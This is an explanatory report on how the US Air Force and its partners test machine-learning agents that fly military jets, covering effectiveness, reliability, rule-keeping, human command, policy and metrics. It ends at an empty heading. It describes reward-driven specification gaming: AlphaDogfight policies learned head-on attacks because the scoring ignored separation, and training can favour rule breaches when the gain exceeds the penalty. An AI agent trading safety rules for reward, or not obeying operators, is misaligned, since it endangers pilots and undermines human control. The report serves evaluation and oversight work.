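# Testing AI Pilots of Military Aircraft for Reliability and Responsible Conduct as Well as Effectiveness

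## What is being tested, and why winning is not enough

Since December 2022 the United States Air Force and its research partners have let machine-learning software fly full-size jets. The software, which engineers call an agent, chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres or tactics. Testing an agent combines ordinary flight test, which has decades of established procedure, with the newer practice of evaluating software that learned its behaviour by trial and error instead of following a programmer's rules. Most of the public evidence is American, and much of it comes from the organisations that built or flew the systems. Governments keep much of the detailed data secret.

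In a hypothetical mock gunfight between two F-16s, an AI agent flies one of the jets. The air force's written training rules for mock combat forbid the jets to come within 500 feet of each other (an illustrative figure). The agent turns inside its opponent, holds the other jet in front of its nose for several seconds and scores a kill, but passes 300 feet from it on the way. When the test team repeats the engagement from the same heights, speeds and positions, the agent turns left instead of right, and time runs out with no winner.

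A score of one win and one draw is not much help in evaluating the agent. Mission effectiveness is whether the agent achieved the scenario's military objective. Reliability is whether it would do so again over repeated trials and across the stated range of conditions. The 300-foot pass concerns the norms of responsible use, which are the rules of conduct, law and policy that bind the agent and the people who command it.

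Good results on one of these questions do not guarantee good results on the others. An agent that flew straight and level would always keep the 500-foot separation rule but never win. If an agent crossed at 300 feet in every run, its behavior would be consistent but would endanger the other pilot. The questions overlap, because once a specification includes the 500-foot limit, how often the agent keeps it is also a measure of reliability. But a tester still has to record each breach separately, because even a 95% win rate does not show how many breaches occurred.

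The people who fly these tests draw the same distinctions. Prince's *The AI Test Force*, an article in the air force's own magazine, quotes Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Valpiani warned that a machine-learning algorithm asked to do the same thing twice can produce two completely different outcomes. He said the school's main concern in its work with research agencies was whether the algorithms follow the rules that bind human pilots, first in simulation and then in the air.

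### What the agent controls, and how reward trains it

An agent may control the stick and throttle, choose among whole manoeuvres, or decide tactics and leave the flying to a conventional autopilot. Some do more than one of these. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a Lockheed Martin agent that did. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the trials, a contest between simulated F-16s that ended in August 2020. The agent took second place and beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course five fights to none. Its lower layer held three separately trained policies, which are rules that turn what the agent observes into an action. Each policy sent aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands 50 times a second. One manoeuvred to get behind the opponent, and the other two were "shooters", one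 aggressive and one conservative. Ten times a second, an upper layer chose which of the three should fly.

The possible failures depend on the software's level of control. Software that moves the control surfaces can produce a turn that is jerky or overstresses the aircraft, while software that only selects manoeuvres may pick the wrong one even if each one is flown smoothly.

Lockheed Martin's team trained both layers by reinforcement learning. As Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, explain, the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward according to how it performs, and adjusts itself to collect more. In symbols, training searches for the policy π* with the highest expected total reward:

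$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here s is the situation at time t, a is the action, R is the reward for that action in that situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. The designers have to express everything they care about in R or in limits they impose from outside.

AlphaDogfight scored aircraft on the damage they did. An aircraft did damage while its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet ahead and inside a cone two degrees wide, the contest's simplified weapons engagement zone. Damage per second at distance d was (3,000 − d)/2,500, which rose from zero at 3,000 feet to half a point at 1,750 and a full point at 500. The scoring therefore rewarded getting closer to the opponent within that range. An aircraft lost if it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet, but no points were deducted for a near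 miss between aircraft.

Damage of this kind is a sparse reward, since a beginner almost never earns any. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards and penalties by hand, which is called reward shaping. All three policies were penalized for flying too low. Only the positioning policy was penalized for getting too close, and only when it was behind the opponent, to keep it from overshooting. The two shooter policies had neither this penalty nor a reward for approaching from the tail, and they learned to attack from every side, including head on, where two jets have the least time to avoid each other. This was not a malfunction, since the contest was a simulation whose scoring did not account for separation between aircraft, and the team picked its final agent by wins minus losses.

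Adding a penalty for breaking the rule to the reward helps, but training will still favour a breach if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose a win earns 10 points, a breach loses 2, and a close pass that breaks the rule raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%. The pass gains 3 points on average and loses 2, so training will favour it. Gorton and colleagues describe multi-objective reinforcement learning, a variant that keeps a separate reward for each aim, such as success, fuel and safety. This keeps the aims visible, but somebody must still decide how much of one to trade for another.

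Training does not automatically make a policy reliable either. It maximises an average score, so a policy that usually wins decisively but occasionally flies into the ground can score higher than a steady one. Pope and colleagues also found that their policies' performance was sensitive to the starting position and the particular opponent.

When the team moved the agent to a computer with a different type of graphics processor, identical networks with identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The agent made 50 decisions a second, and the differences grew until some wins became losses and some losses became wins. The team suspected, but did not confirm, that the processors rounded numbers differently, and retrained the policies on values with fewer decimal places.

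### The aircraft

Two of the aircraft in this record carry a human pilot. The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, from a Cessna to a Boeing 747. The Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In 2022 and 2023, it flew the first dogfights under an AI agent's control. The VENOM aircraft are ordinary fleet F-16s with an added kit. DARPA (2026) says the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot move between human and AI control with a switch.

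The others have nobody on board. The XQ-58A Valkyrie is an experimental jet on which the Air Force Research Laboratory first flew its own machine-learning agents, on 25 July 2023. The remaining two belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is meant to supply uncrewed jets that fight alongside crewed fighters.

General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and won a production contract in June 2026, according to Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*. By 1 December 2026, it had fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

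Anduril's YFQ-44A had begun flight tests by the end of October 2025, and the company emphasised its semi-autonomous piloting (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave one of these jets broad orders in flight, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The air force did not disclose the manoeuvres or any details of the software (Airforce Technology, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the flying came from a learned agent and how much from conventional code, so the flight is weak evidence about learned agents in particular.

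### Test points, build-up and the people who run them

Flight testers divide their work into test points, each a planned manoeuvre or engagement that a crew flies under set conditions to answer a specific question. For the imagined gunfight, the plan would fix the starting heights, speeds and geometry, what the opponent may do, what ends the run, and which measurements decide the result. Such tight control can look like cheating from outside. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* gives the example of a laser test in which engineers had loaded the target drone's path into the tracking system beforehand. If the question is how well the laser focuses, this keeps a tracking fault from confusing the answer.

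Counts of test points need careful interpretation for the same reason. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a system for keeping an aircraft within safety limits completed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which the human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Those points combined different constraints, so the result covers a range of situations but is much less informative about how often the system would fail in any one of them.

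In a build-up, teams fly test points in order of rising risk, and each step depends on the results of the last. VENOM follows this pattern on a large scale. According to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026), simulation began in 2024 and months of ground tests followed. In June 2026 pilots flew the modified jets to check that they still worked properly and safely, and in July an agent took control in the air. Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes a similar sequence for the XQ-58A's agents: simulation, flights on the X-62A, ground tests, and hardware-in-the-loop runs, which connect real aircraft equipment to a simulated world.

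A programme can also skip a step. Air Combat Evolution, the DARPA programme behind the X-62A dogfights, had planned to fly its agents on subscale aircraft first, but the X-62A let it go straight to a full-size jet with a safety pilot aboard who could take over. The programme manager estimated in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more.

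All of this is developmental testing, which looks for faults and checks specifications while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing traditionally comes afterwards, when representative users try the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for service. Learned software blurs this boundary because developers keep retraining it after it enters service, and a retrained agent may not behave like the one that passed. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists the lack of a clear line between the two kinds of testing among the main ways AI differs from earlier weapons. It also found that the air force was then testing AI largely by ad hoc methods, without formal guidance.

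Several organisations share responsibility for testing. The developer trains the agent and tests it in simulation. Four organisations (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) supplied agents for the X-62A flights of December 2022. The Test Pilot School, part of the 412th Test Wing at Edwards, runs research flights on that aircraft. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, developmental testers from the 96th Test Wing's 40th Flight Test Squadron have done most of the early VENOM flying, in partnership with the 53rd Wing, which mainly does operational testing. The independent tester is the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, which reports to the Chief of Staff, not to the command that develops the aircraft.

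Independence matters here because a developer has an interest in the result. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* lists the 412th Test Wing and a test and evaluation squadron among the units for the October 2026 flight, but does not mention the independent centre.

### What flight adds to simulation

A simulator contains only what its builders put into it. The AlphaDogfight agent received its opponent's exact position, speed and remaining health, with no sensor noise, whereas real sensors give partial and noisy readings. The air, the lag between a command and the aircraft's response, and the onboard computer can also differ from their models, and the trouble with the graphics processors shows that even a small difference can reverse a result. DARPA reported that the first X-62A flights under agents' control had no major issues but differed in some ways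 from the simulated results. It did not say how large the differences were or what kind they were, which is what a tester would most want to know.

A real flight can be partly simulated. In those first tests, the adversaries and weapons existed only as data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an air force test pilot, listed what the X-62A still lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air.

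The first of those gaps began to close in April 2026. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler describes an agent that used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. That is the company's count for its own agent. Kohler, writing for the test wing, confirms the event but gives no number. Neither reports how many intercepts the team attempted or whether the T-38's pilot tried to get away.

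Test flights are also scarce compared with simulation. The research laboratory reported that the agents that flew the XQ-58A had millions of hours in simulation, while their first sortie lasted three hours. A test team cannot repeat all of that simulation in the air, so it has to choose the test points where a difference between the simulator and the aircraft would do the most harm.

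## Deciding what the test must show

A test team must decide which claims about the agent its tests have to support before it can plan the first test point. Four American documents shape that decision: a binding manual for operational testers, two advisory guidebooks for developmental testers and a binding directive on autonomous weapons. The manual sets no pass mark for an AI pilot, and it does not cover reinforcement learning, the method that produced the AlphaDogfight agent.

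### The binding test manual and its gap

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department acquires. Testers must collect the data needed to judge whether a system is effective, suitable, survivable and, where applicable, lethal. A system is effective if a unit can accomplish its mission with it. It is suitable if the unit can keep it in service, which depends on things like reliability, maintenance, safety and training.

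In addition to this traditional list, the manual requires testers of AI to evaluate whether the system follows the department's five ethical principles for AI, how safe and secure it is, and how well people can interpret its decisions. The written test strategy must "document and demonstrate alignment" with the principles in the context of the mission. The manual does not specify how much alignment is enough, and it refers testers to a separate toolkit for the specifics.

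The requirements about human operators are more concrete. Testers must measure how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something nobody intended, and how quickly it responds. They must also find out whether users can predict its actions across the operating envelope and as it leaves that envelope, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time.

The manual's rules on data are also meant to keep developers from training to the test. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which shares no items with the others and includes some situations unlike anything in training. For a dogfighting agent, the equivalent would be starting positions and opponents that the developer never sees. Testers must also consider what happens when engineers compress or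 convert a model to run on different equipment, as the AlphaDogfight agent's trouble with graphics processors shows.

But the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The plan was to extend it once test procedures for these had matured. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. Its standard measures include precision, the share of the model's positive identifications that are right, and recall, the share of real instances that it finds. These measures work well for software that picks out aircraft in infrared images, but not for an agent deciding whether to turn left twelve seconds into a dogfight. That decision has no known correct answer to check against, since a turn that looks like a mistake for five seconds may then win the fight.

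An uncrewed fighter could contain both kinds of software. On a plain reading, the manual would cover the part that recognises a target and exclude the part that learned to fly towards it. A separate instruction would still require operational testing of the aircraft, but testers would have no binding procedure written for this kind of AI. That gap mattered little for the X-62A, a research aircraft, but it matters more for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which the air force is buying, if any of their software was trained with reinforcement learning.

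### Advice for developmental testers

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions, but it explains why older test methods fall short. A learned model's output can be unpredictable and can change sharply after a small change in input, and its many parameters usually have no clear meaning. Testers therefore cannot easily generalise from tested conditions to untested ones. If a conventional aircraft handles well at 10,000 and 20,000 feet, engineers have good physical reasons to expect it to handle well at 15,000. They have weaker reasons to expect that a learned agent's tactics will work at 15,000 feet because they worked at the other two altitudes.

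The guidebook recommends that testers join a project early, while designers can still change the requirements. A feasible test programme should be able to check each requirement. The guidebook also recommends testing whether operators trust the system about as much as its record deserves, and whether the project follows the department's policies on responsible AI. It considers ordinary test methods adequate for software whose rules were written by people. A test team therefore needs to know which of an aircraft's decisions come from a learned agent before it chooses its methods.

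The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is the guidance that most closely fits an AI pilot. It covers military systems that act independently in the physical world, including the air, whether their behaviour comes from machine learning or from complex written rules. But it is "not a directive", so a programme may ignore it.

This guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, subjective or impossible to test. It also notes that removing the human operator moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers. Its recommended methods include assurance cases, runtime assurance, adversarial testing (a deliberate search for conditions that make the system fail) and certification of one task at a time. It offers less guidance on human command, because the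 department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

### Human judgment over weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is binding policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed vehicles with a remote operator or a crew on board. It can therefore apply to an armed jet whether or not anyone is in the cockpit.

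The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A tester can check this, for example, by letting a simulated target escape across a boundary and watching whether the aircraft follows.

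The phrase "appropriate levels" is much harder to test. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the original 2012 directive by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that anyone proposing an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. The directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart for the review and a working group to oversee it, but no major new limits.

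The directive therefore does not require a human to approve every shot. Somebody has to define, for the particular aircraft, which decisions a person makes, with what information and in how much time. Without that definition, testers could not judge the result a pass or a failure.

### The five principles

The Pentagon adopted its AI ethical principles in a February 2020 memorandum. Flight tests can provide a lot of evidence about some of them but very little about others.

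- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI. A flight cannot show who is answerable. This takes orders, approval records and a written chain of command, although a flight can show whether the commander had enough time and information to make a real decision.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. This has an obvious meaning for software that sorts people and a thinner one for a dogfighting agent. The nearest equivalent is uneven performance, such as a target recogniser that learned mostly from pictures of military jets and misreads airliners. Testers can compare its error rates for different aircraft, but they have to audit the training data to find out what it never saw.
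- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and design. The evidence is mostly documents, including the reward settings, the training history and the software versions. Flight does allow one useful check, which is whether the recorders kept enough data for engineers to reconstruct why an agent flew too close to another jet.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. This is broader than reliability in the engineering sense of consistent performance. Simulation and flight supply most of the evidence, but only once somebody has written down the uses.
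- Governable: the system does what its designers intended, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and lets people disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves. Testers can try the off switch in flight. Detection is harder to test, because the testers first have to provoke the unintended behaviour, and they would usually do so in simulation.

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that defence organisations must follow. Britain's five principles, from a 2022 policy, are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Understanding covers much of what the American principle "traceable" covers. Britain has no separate counterpart to "governable", since its principle of responsibility includes a clearly defined means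 of human control. JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to name senior officers for responsible AI, whom a tester can ask when a principle is unclear.

The British arrangement puts human control and accountability under one heading. The American one separates them, which is probably more convenient for testing. An aircraft's off switch can work every time even though nobody has decided who may use it, and a tester should record these as separate findings.

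### What is in force at the end of 2026

American policy changed twice in 2026 without formally withdrawing the principles. In January, the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy for accelerating military AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), responsible AI under the strategy means using models free from suppliers' usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it, sets new timelines and calls for metrics of AI's effect on the mission.

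These provisions do little to help someone test an AI pilot. A contract without usage restrictions does not show whether an agent keeps its distance from other aircraft. The metrics concern mission effectiveness, so on GAO's account the strategy gives programmes a new reason to measure winning without a comparable one for measuring conduct. GAO still describes responsible AI as the department's way of carrying out the 2020 principles, which suggests that the principles remain in effect.

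Then, on 5 June, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and complies with law and policy. Its definitions are more useful to a tester than the strategy's. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those the system was not intended for. Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action.

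A team should report results for reliability and robustness separately. Suppose an agent works in 98 of 100 engagements inside its stated envelope and in 12 of 20 outside it. Pooling these gives 110 out of 120, or about 92%, which describes neither situation. The team should report 98% as evidence of reliability and 60% as evidence of robustness.

The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In July, an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the update should tighten the directive's definitions rather than overhaul the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of *Washington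 Post* reporting. No revision appears to have become public by the start of December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

A programme that starts testing now could therefore face different rules before it finishes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

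UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying the *Washington Post*, reports that the two countries had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from draft UN rules on autonomous weapons, along with a requirement that a human verify targets. The draft was only advisory, and the *Post*'s account relied partly on unnamed people who knew of the closed talks. The deletions would not change what American testers have to do, since the president's memorandum still requires reliability.

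### Whether the requirements should be lighter

The case for lighter requirements is mainly that delay can do harm. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed their own. A weapon still in testing cannot protect anyone, and if an enemy fields a worse but adequate system first, the extra testing may have led to deaths.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this reasoning official procedure for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the order he signed on 28 September 2026. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Officials must reuse test results that another service has already accepted, and may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest low or manageable risk,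 officials will give interim approval while others finish the paperwork.

The order does not apply to AI pilots, but its ideas could. Reusing test results would save scarce flights, and an interim approval could let an agent fly simple intercepts while testing of dogfights continued. The hard part is deciding what counts as a material change. Old test results still hold after a mechanic replaces a radio with an identical one, but they may not hold after a developer retrains an agent, even though the aircraft looks the same and the software has the same name.

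In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing helps ensure that systems work as intended and that operators understand their limits. GAO notes that the Defense Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI expected trust to speed up adoption, since people hesitate to use a system they have no reason to rely on.

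Daniels is right that the two overlap, but the 300-foot pass in the imagined gunfight showed that they are not the same. The stronger argument against cutting tests is that the same flights often supply evidence on several questions. A team that drops twenty engagements loses twenty chances to see whether the agent wins, breaks a rule or ignores an order.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. More testing would only partly meet this objection. Tests could show that an aircraft obeys its operator 99 times out of 100, but not whether anyone should delegate the decision to kill, or who should be held responsible when the aircraft does not obey.

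GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets, six priorities that a 2021 memorandum added to the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets were "a memo" and not a department instruction. Military Times reported that the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan by April 2026, and the office in charge was short of staff.

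Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey also does not show that any of the systems misbehaved. But its findings mean that a test team cannot assume its project's requirements already contain the principles. If no requirement covers separation from other aircraft, the testers will have to notice the omission and ask for one.

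### Turning a principle into something a team can test

"The agent shall be reliable" is not a testable requirement, because almost any results could be said to satisfy it. A team has to turn it into a claim, a statement that could prove false. The team then chooses a measure (the quantity to record) and a threshold (the value that counts as a pass). The operating envelope sets the conditions in which the claim applies. Finally, the team decides whether the evidence for the claim should come from simulation, flight, documents, interviews or some combination.

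The team should set the threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise, if an agent wins 62% of its engagements, the team will be strongly tempted to set the threshold at 60%. A training rule may already supply a threshold, such as a minimum distance. For effectiveness, the team can have human pilots fly the same engagements and use their results as the standard. For rare and dangerous failures, the threshold should depend on how much harm one failure would do.

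The envelope matters as much as the threshold. A narrow claim needs less evidence than a broad one, so a programme in a hurry can save time honestly by claiming less. An agent that has only fought one opponent at a time, in clear weather, might earn approval for those conditions only. But people may forget the conditions and remember only that the agent "passed".

The table below works through four claims for the imagined F-16 gunfight. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

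| Question | Claim | Measure | Threshold | Operating envelope | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The agent gets into position for a valid simulated gun shot at least as often as trained pilots do | Share of engagements with a valid shot before time runs out | At least 60%, and no lower than the pilots' share from the same starts | One opponent, 10,000 to 25,000 feet, clear weather, opponent's position supplied by data link | Simulation across the envelope, then matched flights by the agent and by human pilots |
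| Reliability | The agent completes engagements without a software failure | Share of engagements with a frozen command, an unexplained disconnection or another departure from the specification | No more than 1 in 100, at a confidence level fixed in advance | Same conditions, with repeated runs from identical starts | Many runs on the aircraft's own computer on the ground, with a smaller number in flight |
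| Rule-keeping | The agent stays at least 500 feet from the other jet | Smallest distance in each engagement, with every breach listed separately | No breaches in flight, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in simulation | Same conditions, including opponents that turn suddenly towards the agent | Position data from both jets, plus a log of every time a safety system or pilot stepped in |
| Human command | The aircraft breaks off an attack when its operator orders it to | Time from the order to the start of the turn away, and share of orders obeyed | Every order obeyed, within 3 seconds | Normal and degraded radio links, with an operator who did not help develop the agent | Flights with unannounced orders to stop, operator interviews and written records of who may give the order |

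The team should report the result for each row separately and should not average the four into a score.

The human command row also needs evidence that no instrument on the aircraft can collect. Telemetry can show that the jet turned away 2.4 seconds after the order, but testers also need to know whether the operator had the authority to give the order and understood the situation well enough to give it at the right time.

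### Linking the evidence in an assurance case

A table is a good way to plan individual tests, but it does not show why the results should persuade anyone. This is the job of an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. For the 500-foot rule, the argument might need four supporting claims:

1. The instruments measure the distance between the jets accurately enough.
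2. In simulation, the agent kept its distance throughout the envelope.
3. The simulator predicts distances in real flight closely enough for its results to count.
4. The software on the aircraft is the same version that the team tested in simulation.

Writing out the argument reveals problems that a list of test results would not. For example, if each jet's recorded position can be off by 25 feet, a recorded gap of 520 feet could really be 470. The team would then have to treat any recorded gap under 550 feet as a possible breach of the 500-foot minimum, or fit better instruments.

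The structure also shows which test results a team can reuse after a change and which tests it must repeat. When the developer retrains the agent, the instruments remain as accurate as before, so the evidence of their accuracy still holds. The team must repeat the simulation runs because they describe the old agent's behaviour. The comparison between the simulator and real flight may still hold, but only if the new agent flies in the ways that the comparison covered. If it has learned to make much tighter turns, the simulator may be inaccurate for those turns, and nobody has checked.

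A serious weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the claim to be true. An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The work that should have found the danger was poor, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that those who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for decades.

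A partial remedy is to have someone outside the development team list the ways each claim could be false, and to require the team to answer each one. For the 500-foot rule, a reviewer might object that every opponent in the flight tests turned predictably. The reviewer might also object that the runtime assurance system may have pushed the jets apart several times, so the recorded distances would show that the protected aircraft was safe but would be weak evidence about the agent itself. If the team cannot answer an objection with its existing evidence, it needs another test point or a narrower claim.

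## Measuring whether the agent achieves its mission

The effectiveness row in the table above uses one measure, the share of engagements in which the agent gets a valid simulated gun shot. Test teams can also count wins and losses, time how long the agent holds a firing position, or record whether it survives and finishes its assigned task. An agent can do well on any one of these and still be of little use in combat, so a team needs to know what each measure leaves out.

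### What each measure leaves out

A win rate depends on how the scenario defines a win. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, flying too low counted as a loss, and a fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw. Pope and colleagues report that the agent Lockheed Martin later entered in the final won 191 of 300 evaluation fights, lost 57 and drew 52. It won eight of those fights because the opponent flew too low, not because it shot the opponent down. A tester would want to know whether the agent forced the opponent down in those eight fights or was just lucky.

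Ranking agents by wins minus losses, as Lockheed Martin's team did, can give very different agents the same score. An agent with 10 wins, no losses and 90 draws scores 10, and so does one with 50 wins, 40 losses and 10 draws. If these results carried over to war, an air force using the second agent would lose 40 jets in every 100 fights.

Time in a firing position gives a tester more data when flights are few, because even a drawn fight usually includes some. But it counts every second equally. Under AlphaDogfight's damage formula, ten seconds at 2,900 feet did 0.4 points of damage, while one second at 1,000 feet did 0.8. The contest also gave credit for pointing the nose at the opponent, without simulating bullets. A real cannon shell takes about a second to travel 3,000 feet, and a jet crossing at 400 knots moves nearly 700 feet in that time, so an agent that had learned to point straight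 at the jet instead of aiming ahead of it would miss.

Counting valid simulated shots deals with this problem. When the agent "fires", a computer model calculates whether the shell or missile would have reached the target, given the range, the angles and what the target did next. The count is only as accurate as the weapon model, and it leaves out shots that would have missed. Four valid missile shots from four attempts are much better than four from twelve, especially for a jet that carries only two missiles.

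An agent can get a perfect survival score by running away. Missile-evasion tests, such as the X-62A tests described in Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*, measure only survival, and an agent could dodge every missile while enemy bombers flew past it. How much survival should count also depends on the aircraft, since a commander might accept losing an uncrewed jet to save a crewed one.

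Task completion is usually the measure closest to what a commander wants. If the task is to escort a bomber, an agent that shoots down two fighters while a third reaches the bomber has failed, whatever its win rate. But task completion can credit the agent for things it did not do, such as when the bomber arrives safely because the enemy never found it.

Testers also need to define the task. For the 27 intercepts by its agent on the X-62A, Lockheed Martin describes the goal as "a tactical intercept position", but does not give the required distance, angle or duration. It also does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate could be 100% (27 of 27) or 45% (27 of 60). A company executive said the flights showed that its AI could act on sensor data "effectively and reliably", but the number of successes alone cannot show reliability. The 27 successes are good evidence for the flights'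 more modest stated aim, which was to show that the aircraft could use real sensor data to guide the agent's behaviour.

### How the setup changes the score

An agent's score can vary greatly with its opponent. One of Lockheed Martin's other candidates won 58 of 100 fights against an early version of the team's agent, but only 38 of 100 against a simpler, more conservative policy. The team had picked these two opponents and a third from its own work because they resembled earlier versions of its competitors' agents. The candidate that did best against all three went to the final event, where it lost the championship to an agent from another company, Heron Systems.

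Scripted opponents follow the same rules in every fight, which makes them good for comparing two versions of an agent. However, an agent that trains against them can learn their patterns. Human opponents are more realistic because they adapt, but they never fly exactly the same fight twice. A sensible plan would use scripted opponents during development, then measure the agent's final score against people or software it has never faced.

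The starting geometry can change a score just as much. In the two tests in the invented example below, the same agent usually wins when it starts behind its opponent but not when it starts in front.

| Starting position | Agent's win rate | Share of fights, favourable test | Share of fights, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent | 90% | 80% | One third |
| Neutral | 50% | 10% | One third |
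| In front of the opponent | 20% | 10% | One third |
| **Overall win rate** | | **79%** | **53%** |

Reporting only the overall figure would make the agent look much better in a test with favourable starting positions. Pope and colleagues avoided this in their 300 fights. Against each opponent, the agent flew each of 50 starting situations once from each side, with a nearly equal mix of offensive, defensive and neutral positions. Any advantage built into a start therefore helped both aircraft equally.

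The test starts resembled some of the training starts. In about a quarter of its training fights, the part of the agent that chose between policies trained on starts modelled on those of the contest. The team added random variation to keep the agent from fitting those starts too closely, but the results are still better evidence of how it performs from familiar starts than from unfamiliar ones.

The team should also compare the agent's win rate with that of experienced pilots who fly from the same starts against the same opponents. An agent that wins 60% of its fights is worse than pilots who win 80% but better than pilots who win 40%. The comparison is fair only if the agent and the pilots get the same information, fly the same type of aircraft and follow the same rules. The team should use several pilots, since one may have a bad day, and report how experienced they are. If the pilots fly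 in a simulator, they also need time to get used to it.

A second baseline would be conventional software. If a simple scripted program wins 55% of the same fights, the learned agent's 60% is a small improvement, and a programme might reasonably prefer the script, whose behaviour is easier to check.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

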